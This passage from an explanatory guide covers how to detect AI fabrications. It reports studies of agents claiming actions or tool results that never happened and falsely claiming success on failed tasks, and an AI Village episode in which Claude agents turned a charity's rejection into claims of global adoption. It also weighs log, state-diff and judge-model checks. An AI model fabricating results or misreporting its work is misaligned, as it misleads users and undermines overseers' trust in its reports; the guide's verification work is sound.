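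A program can read the status line and warn the user or stop the answer. When the model wrote FAILED, the response was honest more than 99.6% of the time. When it left out the line, it fabricated in 46% to 49% of cases, so software should treat a missing line as a warning too. The status line is useful, but it can't replace the execution record because the model writes the line itself. Sethi and colleagues saw some responses with a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation of the failure.

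### When the answer comes before the tool runs

Models can fabricate a tool's result even when the tool works. Gurram's study, first posted in April 2026 and later revised, tested 13 models in the same software, which discarded a tool request whenever a final answer came with it. Nothing made a model stop after writing the request, so it could go on to write the result it expected. No tool ran in 469 of the proprietary models' runs, and in 462 of those the model had written a request and a final answer together.

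Gurram used a fixed rule that counted a run as a fabrication if the answer gave a result or claimed an action that depended on a tool when no tool had returned anything. Refusals, blank placeholders and statements of intent didn't count. The rule missed roughly a third of the cases that a language model flagged as fabricated, so its rates are lower bounds. The last column of the table gives the rates based on that model's judgments, which nobody has yet checked by hand.

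| Model | Runs | No tool call | Fabricated, fixed rule | Fabricated, model's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 200 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 30% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 12% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 14% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 15% | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 200 | 60% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
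| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 39% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 24% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 95% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 63% | 42.5% | 48.5% |

These rates depend on the software as well as the models. Gurram expects that much of the fabrication would disappear if the software either stopped the model after it made a request or rejected any final answer that followed a request the software hadn't run. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how often these models fabricate in a finished product.

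The software created the opportunity to invent a result, but the models differed in how often they did so after skipping the tool call. GPT-4.1 mini rarely skipped the call, but when it did, it fabricated a result in 28 of 30 cases, as judged by the model. GPT-4o mini skipped the call in 120 runs and fabricated a result in 29 of them.

Simulated tools don't seem to be the reason models give confident answers without a successful tool call. In a smaller test, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones, such as web search and a Python runner. They gave such answers in 13.8% of the runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of the runs with real tools.

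### The check, step by step

To catch a fabricated action, a checker compares the model's claims with evidence that the model didn't write:

1. List every action that the answer claims, one at a time.
2. Look for each action in the execution record, and compare the tool, the values sent to it and the result.
3. Compare the system that the action should have changed before and after the session.
4. If the action should have produced a file, open it and test its type, size and content.

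Suppose the chatbot in the Ghent example writes that it searched for crash data, wrote an 11-page report, emailed it to the city's mobility office and left the original spreadsheet unchanged. Each of these four claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Execution record | File or system afterwards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched for crash data | A search ran and returned ten results | A search shouldn't change anything | True |
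| Wrote an 11-page report | Code ran and saved a PDF | The PDF has one page | The file is real, but the page count is false |
| Emailed the report | No call to an email tool | No new message in the sent folder | False |
| Left the spreadsheet unchanged | Code saved a file under the spreadsheet's name | Two columns are missing | False |

### Matching claims to the record

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with the records of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with them. A language model split each agent's final message into claims. If a claim named a file or command, a program searched the record for the first entry containing that name. If the agent claimed not to have touched a file, the program accepted the claim only if no entry in the record touched that file.

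These rules settled 45% of the claims. They left out most claims without a specific name, such as "I cleaned up the code", so a language model classified those as supported or unsupported by the record. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich then checked 99 of the model's decisions by hand. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, and the researchers rejected 37 of those. In total, they accepted 36 of the 99 claims.

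The two researchers calculated how often agents make false claims, but rightly drew no conclusion from the figure because of these errors. The errors also suggest that automatic matching works best for claims that name something specific, such as a file, a command or an event. Even then, a matching name isn't enough. An agent that only read `config.py` also leaves an entry with that name, so the checker has to confirm that the entry is an edit before accepting "I updated config.py".

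A failed call can leave a misleading name in the record too. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,801 tool calls by a coding agent and found 9,595 that relied on something that didn't exist or didn't hold in the agent's workspace. Missing files, wrong paths and similar mistakes made up 43% of these. This problem is related to fabrication but differs from it, because the agent requests a nonexistent file instead of presenting one to a user, and the failed call usually produces an error. But a checker that searches only for the file's name would find it in the failed call and might conclude that the file exists.

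StateMirror looks for these mistakes before a call runs. It works out what the call requires, such as a folder or a software package, and checks whether the workspace contains it. In a test on 2,508 calls, 94% of its warnings were correct, and its F1 score of 0.817 implies it caught about 72% of the faulty calls. The test doesn't cover what the agent later tells the user.

A record of a weather lookup supports a claim about London's weather only if the lookup was for London, so checking the record means checking the values sent to the tool as well as the tool's name. In another experiment, Gurram secretly changed one value in the first tool call, for example replacing London with Manchester, so that the tool returned real data about the wrong city. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the correct value. When the altered call ran without errors, 71.0% of the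 answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% when the same models did the same tasks without the change.

Simple automatic comparisons can also raise too many false alarms. One part of a monitor that Gurram tested stopped any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. It stopped 62 answers from GPT-4o mini, but the model otherwise got only 24% of those tasks wrong, compared with 56% of all tasks. One reason was that the monitor treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

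### Comparing the system before and after

A check that starts from the model's claims can miss actions the model didn't report. In the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the final message mentioned only about one action in eleven. Summaries normally leave out routine steps, but the omitted actions could also include deleting a file.

A comparison of the system's state can find such changes. In Agent-Diff, the program that Pysklo and colleagues use for this matches records by their ID and sorts the differences into three groups:

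- added records, which exist only in the second copy
- deleted records, which exist only in the first copy
- changed records, which have the same ID but different contents

In one task, the agent has to create a calendar for an astronomy club, give a co-organiser access, add two events and delete a cancelled rocket-launch viewing from another calendar. The test specifies which records the agent should add, delete or change, what they should contain and how many there should be. Agent-Diff ignores a few fields that change automatically, such as timestamps. Any other change makes the agent fail, so it doesn't pass if it deletes a dentist's appointment along with the right event.

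The method is harder to use outside a test. Agent-Diff runs each agent alone on a private copy of the service, whereas colleagues may edit a real calendar while the agent is working. A checker then needs the service's own history of who changed what. Some actions, such as a phone call or a message to another company's system, don't appear in a database the user controls.

Agent-Diff doesn't compare the changes an agent made with its final message. An agent that admits it couldn't delete an event fails the task in the same way as one that falsely claims to have deleted it. A checker has to add that comparison to find fabrications.

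*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) covers 9,876 customer-service simulations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 tasks because they left the database in the wrong state. In 616 of those failures (36%, or 6% of all simulations), the agent's last message claimed success.

Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom simulations, the customer could also act on the system and see whether a repair had worked. Advani suggests that this kind of independent check discourages false claims, but only the telecom setting had one, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

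Not all 616 cases are fabricated actions. Advani identified claims of success by phrases such as "has been processed" in the last message. If an agent booked the wrong flight and truthfully reported the booking, the database would be wrong and the message would contain such a phrase, but the action would be real. Separating such cases from fabricated actions requires the execution record as well as the final state.

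*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence in one rule. Every change in the system must match a successful action in the record, and vice versa. If the record shows that invoice 12 was deleted but invoice 21 is missing instead, the rule fails in both directions. The rule doesn't test whether the user wanted the change or whether the model described it correctly.

### Opening the file

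A file's existence doesn't prove that it has the right contents. A program can create an empty file called `crash_report.pdf` in a fraction of a second, and that file will appear in a folder listing.

A file size of zero bytes means the file is empty. Checking the type requires looking at the file's first characters, because the extension can be wrong. A genuine PDF normally starts with `%PDF`, and modern Word, Excel and PowerPoint files start with `PK` because they are compressed packages. If `report.xlsx` starts with ordinary text, the model may have saved a plain table with the wrong extension. The data may still be usable, but Excel may refuse to open the file.

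Checking a file's contents takes a person or a more specific test. The one-page sample of *Moby-Dick* would have passed a test of existence, size and type, but it had no pictures. A checker can count pages, rows or images, compare them with the model's description, and then look for placeholder text. If the model describes the file as a summary of 4,000 crashes, the checker can start by counting the rows, though the count won't show whether the crashes are real.

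### Can the record itself be wrong?

An execution record can have gaps even though the model doesn't write it. Many systems protect their logs with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous one. If somebody alters or removes an entry, the codes no longer match.

A hash chain protects only what the software wrote down. In an experiment described in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain detected none of them, but a second log, kept outside that software, revealed all 28.

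For a claimed booking or payment, the calendar or bank usually already keeps such a second log. An entry there is good evidence that something happened, even if the agent's own record is missing, but a missing entry is good evidence that nothing happened only if every action of that kind must pass through the log. For example, an agent with two ways of sending email could use one the log doesn't cover.

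### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Asking the chatbot whether it really made a file provides no new evidence unless the chatbot checks the folder, because the reply comes from the same model that may have invented the file. Transluce's conversations with o3 show how unreliable such replies can be. A retraction isn't conclusive either, since a model that tends to agree with users may withdraw a true claim.

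Asking a second model to read the conversation helps only a little. Advani gave five models transcripts in which an agent had either completed its task or falsely claimed to, and asked them, with several sets of instructions, whether the task was completed. The best AUC was 0.65 (0.5 is chance), even when the model also received the full task requirements. The models gave more credit to conversations that ended with confident wording. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

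Advani also reports that model judges scored only 0.54 on a second set of tasks, from the AppWorld benchmark. This is weak evidence against the judges, because the score measured how well they told false claims of success from admitted failures, while the judges were asked whether each task was complete. All the AppWorld tasks in the comparison had failed, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored about 0.5.

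Gurram's results are stronger evidence against judging by text alone. A scoring method that looked for words from a reference text accepted 63.4% of 306 answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash. When Gurram checked the tools called, the values sent and the results returned, only 5.6% were correct. The others often mentioned the right city or event even though the model hadn't looked anything up.

Asking the model is more useful when the request prompts it to get evidence from outside its own text. It can answer "Did you save the report?" without checking, but "list the files in the folder with their sizes" is more likely to make it run code. The listing counts as evidence only if it appears in the product's activity panel or another part of the record, because the model can also write a false listing in its message.

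### What a user without the record can do

Many products show users little or nothing of the execution record. The most reliable alternative is to look where the result should be. A user can open the calendar, sent folder or order history without following a link from the chatbot. If the result is a file, the user can download it straight away, open it and save a copy outside the product.

If the download fails, the user can ask for a very small text file in the same session. If that file arrives, the product can make and deliver files, and the user can ask for the report again. If it doesn't, the product may lack a tool for making files or have a download fault. In either case, the user may still get the content by asking for the report's text in the chat, but text that first appears at that point doesn't prove that the earlier file existed.

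To test whether a chatbot can run code on a file, the user can upload a document and ask for its SHA-256 checksum, a 64-character code calculated from the file's contents, then calculate the checksum on their own computer. A model can't realistically guess the code, so a match means that a program processed the file, though it doesn't confirm anything the chatbot claimed to have done earlier.

For a long job, it is safer to ask for finished pieces than for progress reports. The Reddit user in PC Gamer's article reached this conclusion after 16 days, and decided to work on the book one page at a time and to believe a file existed only after receiving it. Requesting and opening a first page takes minutes, so a user can find out early if it never arrives.

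## How do fabricated maps arise, and how can a map be checked?

Opening a map file confirms that the file exists, but the map may still show towns in the wrong place or towns that don't exist. The possible errors depend on whether the model supplied a picture from an image generator, code that draws a map from data, or a link to a map that someone else supposedly published.

| What the model offers | Where the positions come from | Typical failures |
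|---|---|---|
| A generated picture | Patterns in the images the generator learned from | Invented names, real names in the wrong place, false borders |
| Code that draws a map | A data file, or coordinates the model wrote itself | A blank page, the wrong data, or markers in the wrong place |
| A link to a map elsewhere | Whoever published the map | No such page, or a page without the promised content |

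A single map can combine two of these, for example when a forecaster lays real wind data over a generated background.

### Pictures of maps

An image generator draws new pictures that resemble the ones it learned from. East of Nowhere, a blog that tried GPT-4o's image generator on maps of the United Kingdom, describes the results as roughly a blend of maps posted online. The generator used no geographic data, which would tie each place to its coordinates. On a generated map, the label "Ghent" is a group of pixels shaped like letters, with no link to the city's position, so the generator can misspell it, draw it twice or put it in the sea.

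Map of the Week's *Bad AI Maps* (2026) collects examples of these errors. One map has two Hamburgs and shows a north-south route running east-west. Another puts Rome in France and "Rom" in Spain.

### The forecast for "Whata Bod"

The US National Weather Service published a map of this kind in January 2026. Mellen's *‘Whata Bod’*, an article for the Washington Post, gives the fullest account. The agency's office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast for Camas Prairie, Idaho, on social media. The entry *General public of Idaho* in the AI Incident Database dates the post to 3 January. The map gave "Orangeotild" a 10% chance of high winds and showed "Whata Bod", just to the south, outside the stronger gusts. Those two towns and several other places on the map do not exist.

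A spokeswoman said that a local office had used AI to create the base map, the background on which forecasters display their data, and that the map had "inadvertently displayed illegible city names". The wind forecast may therefore have been correct, but readers need to find their town on the map to use it.

The spokeswoman also said the office had quickly corrected the map, but the post stayed up until Monday, the day the Washington Post asked about it. Tangermann's *National Weather Service Uses AI to Generate Forecasts* reports that the graphic was about "gusty south winds tonight", so the night it covered had passed by Monday. Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns* adds that the replacement also looked AI-generated, though it had fewer errors.

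The office already had the correct names. Its text forecast for the following day, in the National Weather Service's *Zone Forecast Product* (2026), covers the Orofino and Grangeville region and mentions the city of Kooskia. Anyone who compared the map's labels with a list like that before posting would have seen the problem.

On 25 November, the office in Rapid City, South Dakota, had already posted a forecast map with misspelled place names and the logo of Google's Gemini, though the agency didn't confirm that AI had made it. The agency says that using AI for public material is uncommon but not prohibited. John Sokich, who worked at the agency for 45 years, told Mellen that its policy is to label experimental products, and he thought the missing label was an oversight.

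### When corrections make a map worse

A user who notices errors will probably ask the chatbot to fix them. Pepinsky, who teaches a course on Southeast Asian politics, tried this with ChatGPT (o4-mini-high) when he wanted a map of the region's language families (*Gen AI Draws Terrible Maps of Southeast Asia*, August 2025).

The first map used national borders as the boundaries between languages, left out Timor-Leste and had colours that didn't match its legend. Pepinsky then asked for labels. The new version put a city called "Hnnooi" on the Chinese island of Hainan, placed Jakarta in Malaysia and put the label for the Sino-Tibetan languages in the sea. When he asked for rivers, mountains and language areas that ignored national borders, the mountains appeared off the coasts and the national borders stayed. A more detailed request for a new map didn't help.

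The labels probably got worse because the generator drew a new picture each time instead of correcting a stored set of positions. Each label he asked for also added another possible error.

The text that came with the first map was much better than the map, and Pepinsky gave the text an A-. He suspects that image tools struggle when there is plenty of text about a subject but little information about where things are. Knowing that Khmer is spoken in Cambodia is enough to write a correct sentence, but not to draw the edge of the Khmer-speaking area. A map of Europe's languages fits this explanation only partly. The generator got Paris right and did worse towards the edges of the continent, although Europe is among the most heavily mapped places in the world.

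Pepinsky then switched to the model o3 and told it to find real data and draw the map from it. He spent about an hour locating files and correcting errors, and got a map that placed four major language families correctly. After a second hour he had one he called "pretty good", though it still showed parts of inland Borneo as Papuan-speaking, possibly because of an error in the source data. He estimated he could have drawn a passable version by hand in ten minutes.

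### Do newer image generators get maps right?

*Information Distortion and Cartographic Quality in AI-Generated Thematic Maps* (Sobczak and Gołębiowska, 2026) reports the broadest recent test. It covered 704 maps, 88 from each of eight tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Midjourney. The maps showed July temperatures, population density, political divisions or biomes for areas ranging from the whole world to small administrative units. Each prompt named the type of map and asked for a title, legend, labels and borders.

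The maps scored best on titles, style, layout and coverage of the requested area, and worst on the data shown, place names and borders. This combination is misleading because a tidy layout makes a map look reliable. The choice of tool affected quality most, followed by the area shown. But Sobczak and Gołębiowska don't give the model versions or the scores, so we can't use the study to estimate how often the newest generators misplace a town.

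Image generators have become much better at lettering. *Artificial Intelligence and the Spatial Documentation of Languages* (2024) recounts that Kang, Zhang and Roth found made-up words on maps from DALL·E 2 in 2023. The software maker Meow Apps (2026) asked several generators for a map of the Japanese town of Onomichi. A Google model released in August 2025 drew squiggles for labels, but Meow Apps says legible text arrived in 2026. Readers have therefore lost garbled text as a warning sign, because a name can be spelled correctly and still appear in the wrong country.

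In July 2026, the US State Department showed such a map at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro, meant to show six African countries that receive American health funding. Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) reports that every country on it was mislabelled, with Nigeria landlocked in the Sahara and Mozambique in the Horn of Africa. The image contained a watermark indicating that it was made with OpenAI's tools. IBTimes UK's *Trump Staff Cuts Blamed After Watermarked OpenAI Map Mislabels Africa* (2026) reports that Cameroon was listed but not placed on the map. The department took responsibility and said a team member had changed the slides in a hurry.

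A commenter on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) compared the coloured areas with an atlas and concluded that they were drainage basins rather than countries, partly because white patches in them matched Lake Victoria and Lake Turkana. If so, the names and shapes were both real but wrongly paired.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a mode that can search the web before drawing, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* claims better accuracy in infographics. Searching should help with facts, but Pepinsky's first map was wrong even though the facts that came with it were mostly accurate. *Visual Generation in the New Era*, a 2026 survey that tested GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana, used generated illustrations itself and warns that an expert still has to verify them.

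### Maps drawn by code

A model that can run code can write a program that reads a data file and draws each place at its recorded coordinates. This avoids the main weakness of generated pictures, but the program can still fail.

In *Chat2Map* (2026), Zhang, Ma and colleagues built an agent that makes interactive web maps from written requests, using the Chinese map service Tianditu. It first works out the structure of any data file the user uploads, so the model doesn't have to guess the field names. Then it writes the page, opens it in a real browser, collects error messages and inspects the rendered map. It revises the code and repeats these checks until the page runs and looks reasonably close to the request.

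Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on 30 tasks. On directive-based tasks, which describe the map mainly in words, 80% of its code ran and it succeeded on 70% of the tasks. It also succeeded on 70% of the tasks that depended on uploaded data, while the comparison models completed none of them. Without the constraints on how the model worked, the success rate fell to 36.7%. Zhang and colleagues also tried the system with GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Qwen-Max, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models.

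The gap between 80% and 70% shows that a program can run without producing the right map. The gap itself is tiny, since the percentages only fit groups of 10 and 20 tasks, which makes it one or two maps. But there are several ways for it to happen:

- **Swapped coordinates.** GeoJSON, a common format for map data, puts longitude first, while the mapping library Leaflet expects latitude first. Ghent is at about 51.05° N, 3.72° E. With the numbers swapped, its marker lands in the Indian Ocean off Somalia. The program reports no error because both numbers are valid.
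- **Coordinates from memory.** The model may type positions into the program instead of reading them from a file. The map then has the same problem as a reference written from memory.
- **The wrong column.** A map of crashes per resident may actually show total crashes, which mostly shows where people live.
- **Errors in the data.** A program will faithfully draw a hospital at the wrong address if the file contains the wrong address.

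A browser test detects a blank page, but neither it nor a check of the design detects a misplaced hospital. *Agentic Hazard Mapper* (2026) describes CartoAgent, a map-styling system in which one agent evaluates whether the map is visually effective and informative, but a map can be both and still be false.

Assistants with code tools can now build working interactive maps from a single conversation. On 31 July 2026, the ICA Commission on Map Design's *International Ranger Day (212/365)* presented a map of park rangers' deaths, made with a customised version of ChatGPT. The prompt asked for totals by country, figures by year and charts that filter the map. The mapmaker joked about never needing to visit a data portal again, which suggests that the assistant also supplied the data. For another map in the series, *Happy Intellectual Property Day! (116/365)*, the user uploaded datasets and definitions.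 That kind of map is much easier to check because the user already has the original data.

Experts don't always check maps. The Map Room's *Gatekeepers, Luddites, Haters and AI-Generated Maps* quotes the cartographer Daniel Huffman, who found serious errors in some AI-generated maps that the same commission had shared. One US map had two Ohios. He objected mainly that the commission kept posting maps with known errors without a warning.

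### Links to maps that already exist

The link test described earlier catches many dead links to other people's maps. But map sites often send every visitor the same page and fetch the data separately, so the server can report success even if the map is empty.

Links to general map services can also mislead. An OpenStreetMap address can end in the zoom level, latitude and longitude, as in `#map=14/51.05/3.72`. A model can write such an ending for any spot on Earth without looking anything up, and the link will open a real map of that spot. If the model described the link as a map of crash sites in Ghent, the user will see streets and buildings but no crash sites.

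### How to check a map

The following procedure works for all three kinds of map, though a picture allows fewer of the tests.

1. **Open the link and use the map.** Zoom in, click a marker and change a filter. If the model described an interactive map and nothing responds, the user may be looking at a picture. If the year changes but the markers don't, the filter may not work.
2. **List every label.** For an interactive map, the data file is a better source than the screen, because many maps hide labels until the user zooms in.
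3. **Look up each name in a gazetteer.** Limit the search to the area on the map, since many places share a name.
4. **Compare positions.** Measure the distance between the marker and the position in the gazetteer.
5. **Check borders and containment.** Every place should be inside the right country or region, and every region should have the right neighbours and coastline.
6. **Trace the data to its publisher.** Find the original file and compare the number of places and a few individual entries. If the code contains coordinates but names no source, treat them as unverified.

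Software can help with the second step. *False Claims, Credible Images* (2026), a study of image generators, used a program to read the text in pictures, then gave a language model both the text and the picture because the program made mistakes. The same approach should work for map labels, but a person still needs to compare the list with the image. *CartoMapQA* (2025) found that models tended to undercount the features on maps, although the models it tested are now old. A model might also correct "Hnnooi" to "Hanoi" in its list, which would hide the error.

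The third step also benefits from a human check. In *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), software picked out the names of Vienna's landmarks from image prompts. The researchers then corrected the list and matched each landmark to its entry in Wikidata, an open database, both by hand.

To check whether a marker is inside a region, a program can draw a straight line from the marker to a point far outside the region and count how often the line crosses the border. The marker is inside only if the number of crossings is odd. This test would have caught the errors on the State Department's map, although every name on it would have passed a gazetteer lookup. Map professionals in *Generative AI in Map-Making* (2025) warned that badly drawn political borders could cause disputes. Official maps sometimes show different borders, so a checker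 should note whose version the test uses.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot makes an interactive map of real towns near the Camas Prairie and puts a marker labelled "Grangeville" at 45.76° N, 116.30° W. Looking up the name would not reveal the error, because Grangeville exists. But Weather Underground's *Grangeville, ID Severe Weather Alert* (2026) puts the town at 45.93° N, 116.12° W, so the marker is 0.17° too far south and 0.18° too far west.

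A tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km everywhere. Lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles, so a tenth of a degree of longitude is about 11 km times the cosine of the latitude. Here the cosine is about 0.70, which gives roughly 7.7 km.

| | Difference | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| North-south | 0.17° | 1.7 × 11 = 18.7 km |
| East-west | 0.18° | 1.8 × 7.7 = 13.9 km |
| Straight line | | √(18.7² + 13.9²) ≈ 23 km |

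An error of 23 km is far too large to come from choosing a different point in the same small town. The marker's position matches the coordinates in Weather Underground's *White Bird, ID Severe Weather Alert* (2026), so the chatbot has put Grangeville's name on the neighbouring town of White Bird.

A containment test would have missed this, since both towns are in Idaho County. Conversely, if a town is 500 metres from a state border, a marker one kilometre off may pass a loose distance test but land in the wrong state. The acceptable error depends on the map's purpose. One kilometre hardly matters on a map of a whole state, but on a map of emergency departments it could send someone to the wrong building.

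A picture has no coordinates, so a checker has to compare directions and rough distances. For example, White Bird should be south-west of Grangeville, so if a picture shows it to the north, one of the labels is wrong.

### Real places that fail the lookup

A real place can be missing from a gazetteer or listed under another spelling. Ghent is Gent in Dutch and Gand in French. The country on the State Department's map can be called Ivory Coast or Côte d'Ivoire, and a program that compares text exactly may reject "Cote d'Ivoire" because the accent is missing.

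Accepting similar spellings doesn't solve the problem. Similarity can be measured by counting the letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into another. "Gent" is one change away from "Ghent", but "Bangkak", which appeared on one of Pepinsky's maps, is also one change away from "Bangkok". "Hnnooi" is two changes from "Hanoi", while "Gand", a correct name for Ghent, is three changes from "Ghent". A program that allows two changes would therefore accept "Bangkak" and "Hnnooi" but reject "Gand".

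A safer check requires each name on the map to exactly match one in a multilingual gazetteer, ignoring accents and capital letters. This would accept the "Rom" on the tourist map, because it is the German name for Rome. The position check would then flag it for being in Spain.

Duplicate labels need the same care. The Map Room shows a post about an insurance company's map of Belgium that put Ghent, a city in Flanders, in Wallonia, the mainly French-speaking south, and gave the country a Mediterranean coast. The map also had two Namurs, but that alone could be legitimate, since Namur is both a city and a province.

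Small settlements, new housing estates and local names for hills or beaches may not appear in any gazetteer. If only one label is missing from the gazetteer, a checker can search for it on a local authority's website or an older map before calling it invented. This check is especially worthwhile before a trip, because travellers have gone looking for places that a chatbot made up. If several labels are missing and the rest are misspelled, as on the Idaho forecast, it is better to discard the map and start again from a trustworthy one.

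## How can an invented statistic or data source be recognised?

An invented statistic is usually harder to recognise than an invented link because a false number produces no error message. If a model writes 38% instead of 28%, the result is still a valid percentage. Unlike a journal article, a number also has no identifier to look up, and a web search for "38%" mostly finds unrelated pages.

### Four kinds of false figure

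In the Ghent example, the chatbot cited the city's 2024 road safety survey for its claim that 38% of bicycle crashes happened at junctions. A claim like this can be wrong in at least four ways.

| Problem | How it could arise in Ghent | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The figure has no source | The chatbot writes "about 38%" because that sounds typical | Nobody can find a publication that contains it |
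| The figure is real but the source is wrong | The 38% comes from a national report, and the chatbot credits the city's survey | The survey gives another figure or none |
| The dataset doesn't exist | The city never carried out a survey | The city doesn't list one and confirms that there was none |
| The query was faulty | The chatbot analysed real crash records but counted some crashes twice | A recount gives a different result |

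A figure with no source may still be about right, since a model trained on many road safety reports can make a reasonable estimate. The figure is fabricated if the model presents that estimate as a measurement. A real figure with the wrong source is an unsupported citation, which the claim-support checks described earlier can catch.

A wrong figure from a faulty query is often an honest mistake, because the model did run the calculation. It may also be the hardest kind to notice, since the data and the publisher are real and the execution record shows that the code ran. Suppose Ghent recorded 1,000 crashes, 380 of them (38%) at junctions. A second table lists the people involved, with two for each junction crash and one for each other crash. A program that joins the tables and counts rows instead of crashes finds that 760 of 1,380, or 55%, are at junctions. The program reports no error, and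 55% is a plausible figure.

Wu and colleagues (2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) tested an agent that analysed data on eye patients. Only 8 of its 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory, and two runs produced clinically important errors. Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert check the formulas and the rules for which patients belong in each group before anyone reports the results.

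### Checking a figure step by step

The cheapest checks come first, and many false figures fail at the first or second step.

1. **Find the publisher's own table.** Start from the publisher's website instead of the chatbot's link. A news article that repeats the figure isn't enough, because the journalist may have got it from a chatbot too. If the publisher doesn't list the dataset, it may have renamed or withdrawn it, so it is worth asking before calling the dataset invented.
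2. **Match the definition, place, year and unit.** A count of crashes recorded by the police differs from a count of injured cyclists treated in hospital. Units cause trouble too. A rise from 30% to 38% is 8 percentage points, but it is also an increase of 27%.
3. **Recompute the figure.** If the table gives 380 junction crashes out of 1,000, the division takes seconds. If the chatbot gives a percentage but can't say what it divided by what, there is nothing to recompute.
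4. **Rerun the query.** Read the filters for place and date, run the query on the original file and compare the number of rows with the publisher's total. In the example above, the 1,380 rows would reveal the mistake, because the city recorded only 1,000 crashes.
5. **Treat an empty result as missing data.** A query that finds no defects may mean that there were none, but it may also mean that the query asked about something that isn't in the database.

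To interpret an empty result, a checker can count the records that could have matched. If the database holds 400 inspections of a machine and none found a defect, the recorded defect rate is 0%. If it holds no inspections of that machine, the rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, although some programs display it as 0%.

### The station called BOND-1

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated aerospace factory by querying its database. A user asked for trends in quality problems at the bonding station, where parts are glued together. The agent, which ran on the open model Qwen3-32B, searched for a station called `BOND-1`, but the station's code in the database was `S4`. The query returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality at the station was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of quality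 problems on the line that week.

Chethan writes that the answer also included a chart of failure types and mentioned excessive curing temperatures. An empty result can't have supplied either of these, so the agent may have invented them too, but Chethan doesn't explain where they came from.

In a controlled test, Chethan asked the same model 72 ordinary questions, one for each of 12 tools in each of six simulated businesses, including a drug factory and a warehouse. When the tools accepted any text as an identifier, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), including `CNC-BAY-A` and `TABLET-PRESS-1`, which look like real equipment codes. When the tools accepted only identifiers from a list, the model invented none, and all 72 results were correct.

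The 43% comes from a single model and shouldn't be applied to others. The task also made guessing likely, because the questions used everyday names and the unrestricted tools didn't list the valid codes. A new employee wouldn't know that the bonding station was `S4` either, but could ask for a list of stations. The agent's more serious failure was treating an empty result as good news.

The paper is inconsistent about how often that happened. According to its text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers produced empty results, which the agent misread as "no data available" or "no issues found". But its table lists 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers and attributes them to valid queries. If the text is right, the paper doesn't account for 27 of the 72 queries. If the table is right, valid queries often returned nothing too. The 43% figure is the same either way, but the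 number of false all-clears is uncertain.

The drop to 0% is unsurprising, since the software rejects any identifier that isn't on the list and returns the valid ones. Chethan's system also attaches information to each code, such as the station's possible defects, but the paper concedes that a plain list would probably have prevented most of the inventions. A list can't stop a model from choosing the riveting station, `S3`, instead of `S4`. The query would then return real data about the wrong station, much as Gurram's altered weather lookups returned real data about the wrong city. In an older factory with several naming systems, someone would also have to work out what belongs on the list.

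### How a rejection became a worldwide rollout

A false claim becomes harder to trace once other agents repeat it. This happened in AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and a shared group chat. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, an article by Tekofsky that AI Digest published in late 2025, describes the emails the agents wrote.

Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained false claims, though Tekofsky gives no exact count and doesn't separate invented claims from mistakes. The models had also made up most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

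Many of the emails promoted a website, built by Claude Opus 4.1, that helps people find out which benefits they can claim. One charity, Heifer International, replied to two of the agents, and both replies were rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined, but also that it had "validated" the tool and that this was "social proof". The claim then grew:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable and had tested how fast it loaded. Another agent, o3, had run that test.
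- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and added one or two other charities that were supposedly about to join.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.
- Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

Opus 4.1's stored notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof, so the agent had the evidence to correct the claim but didn't connect the two.

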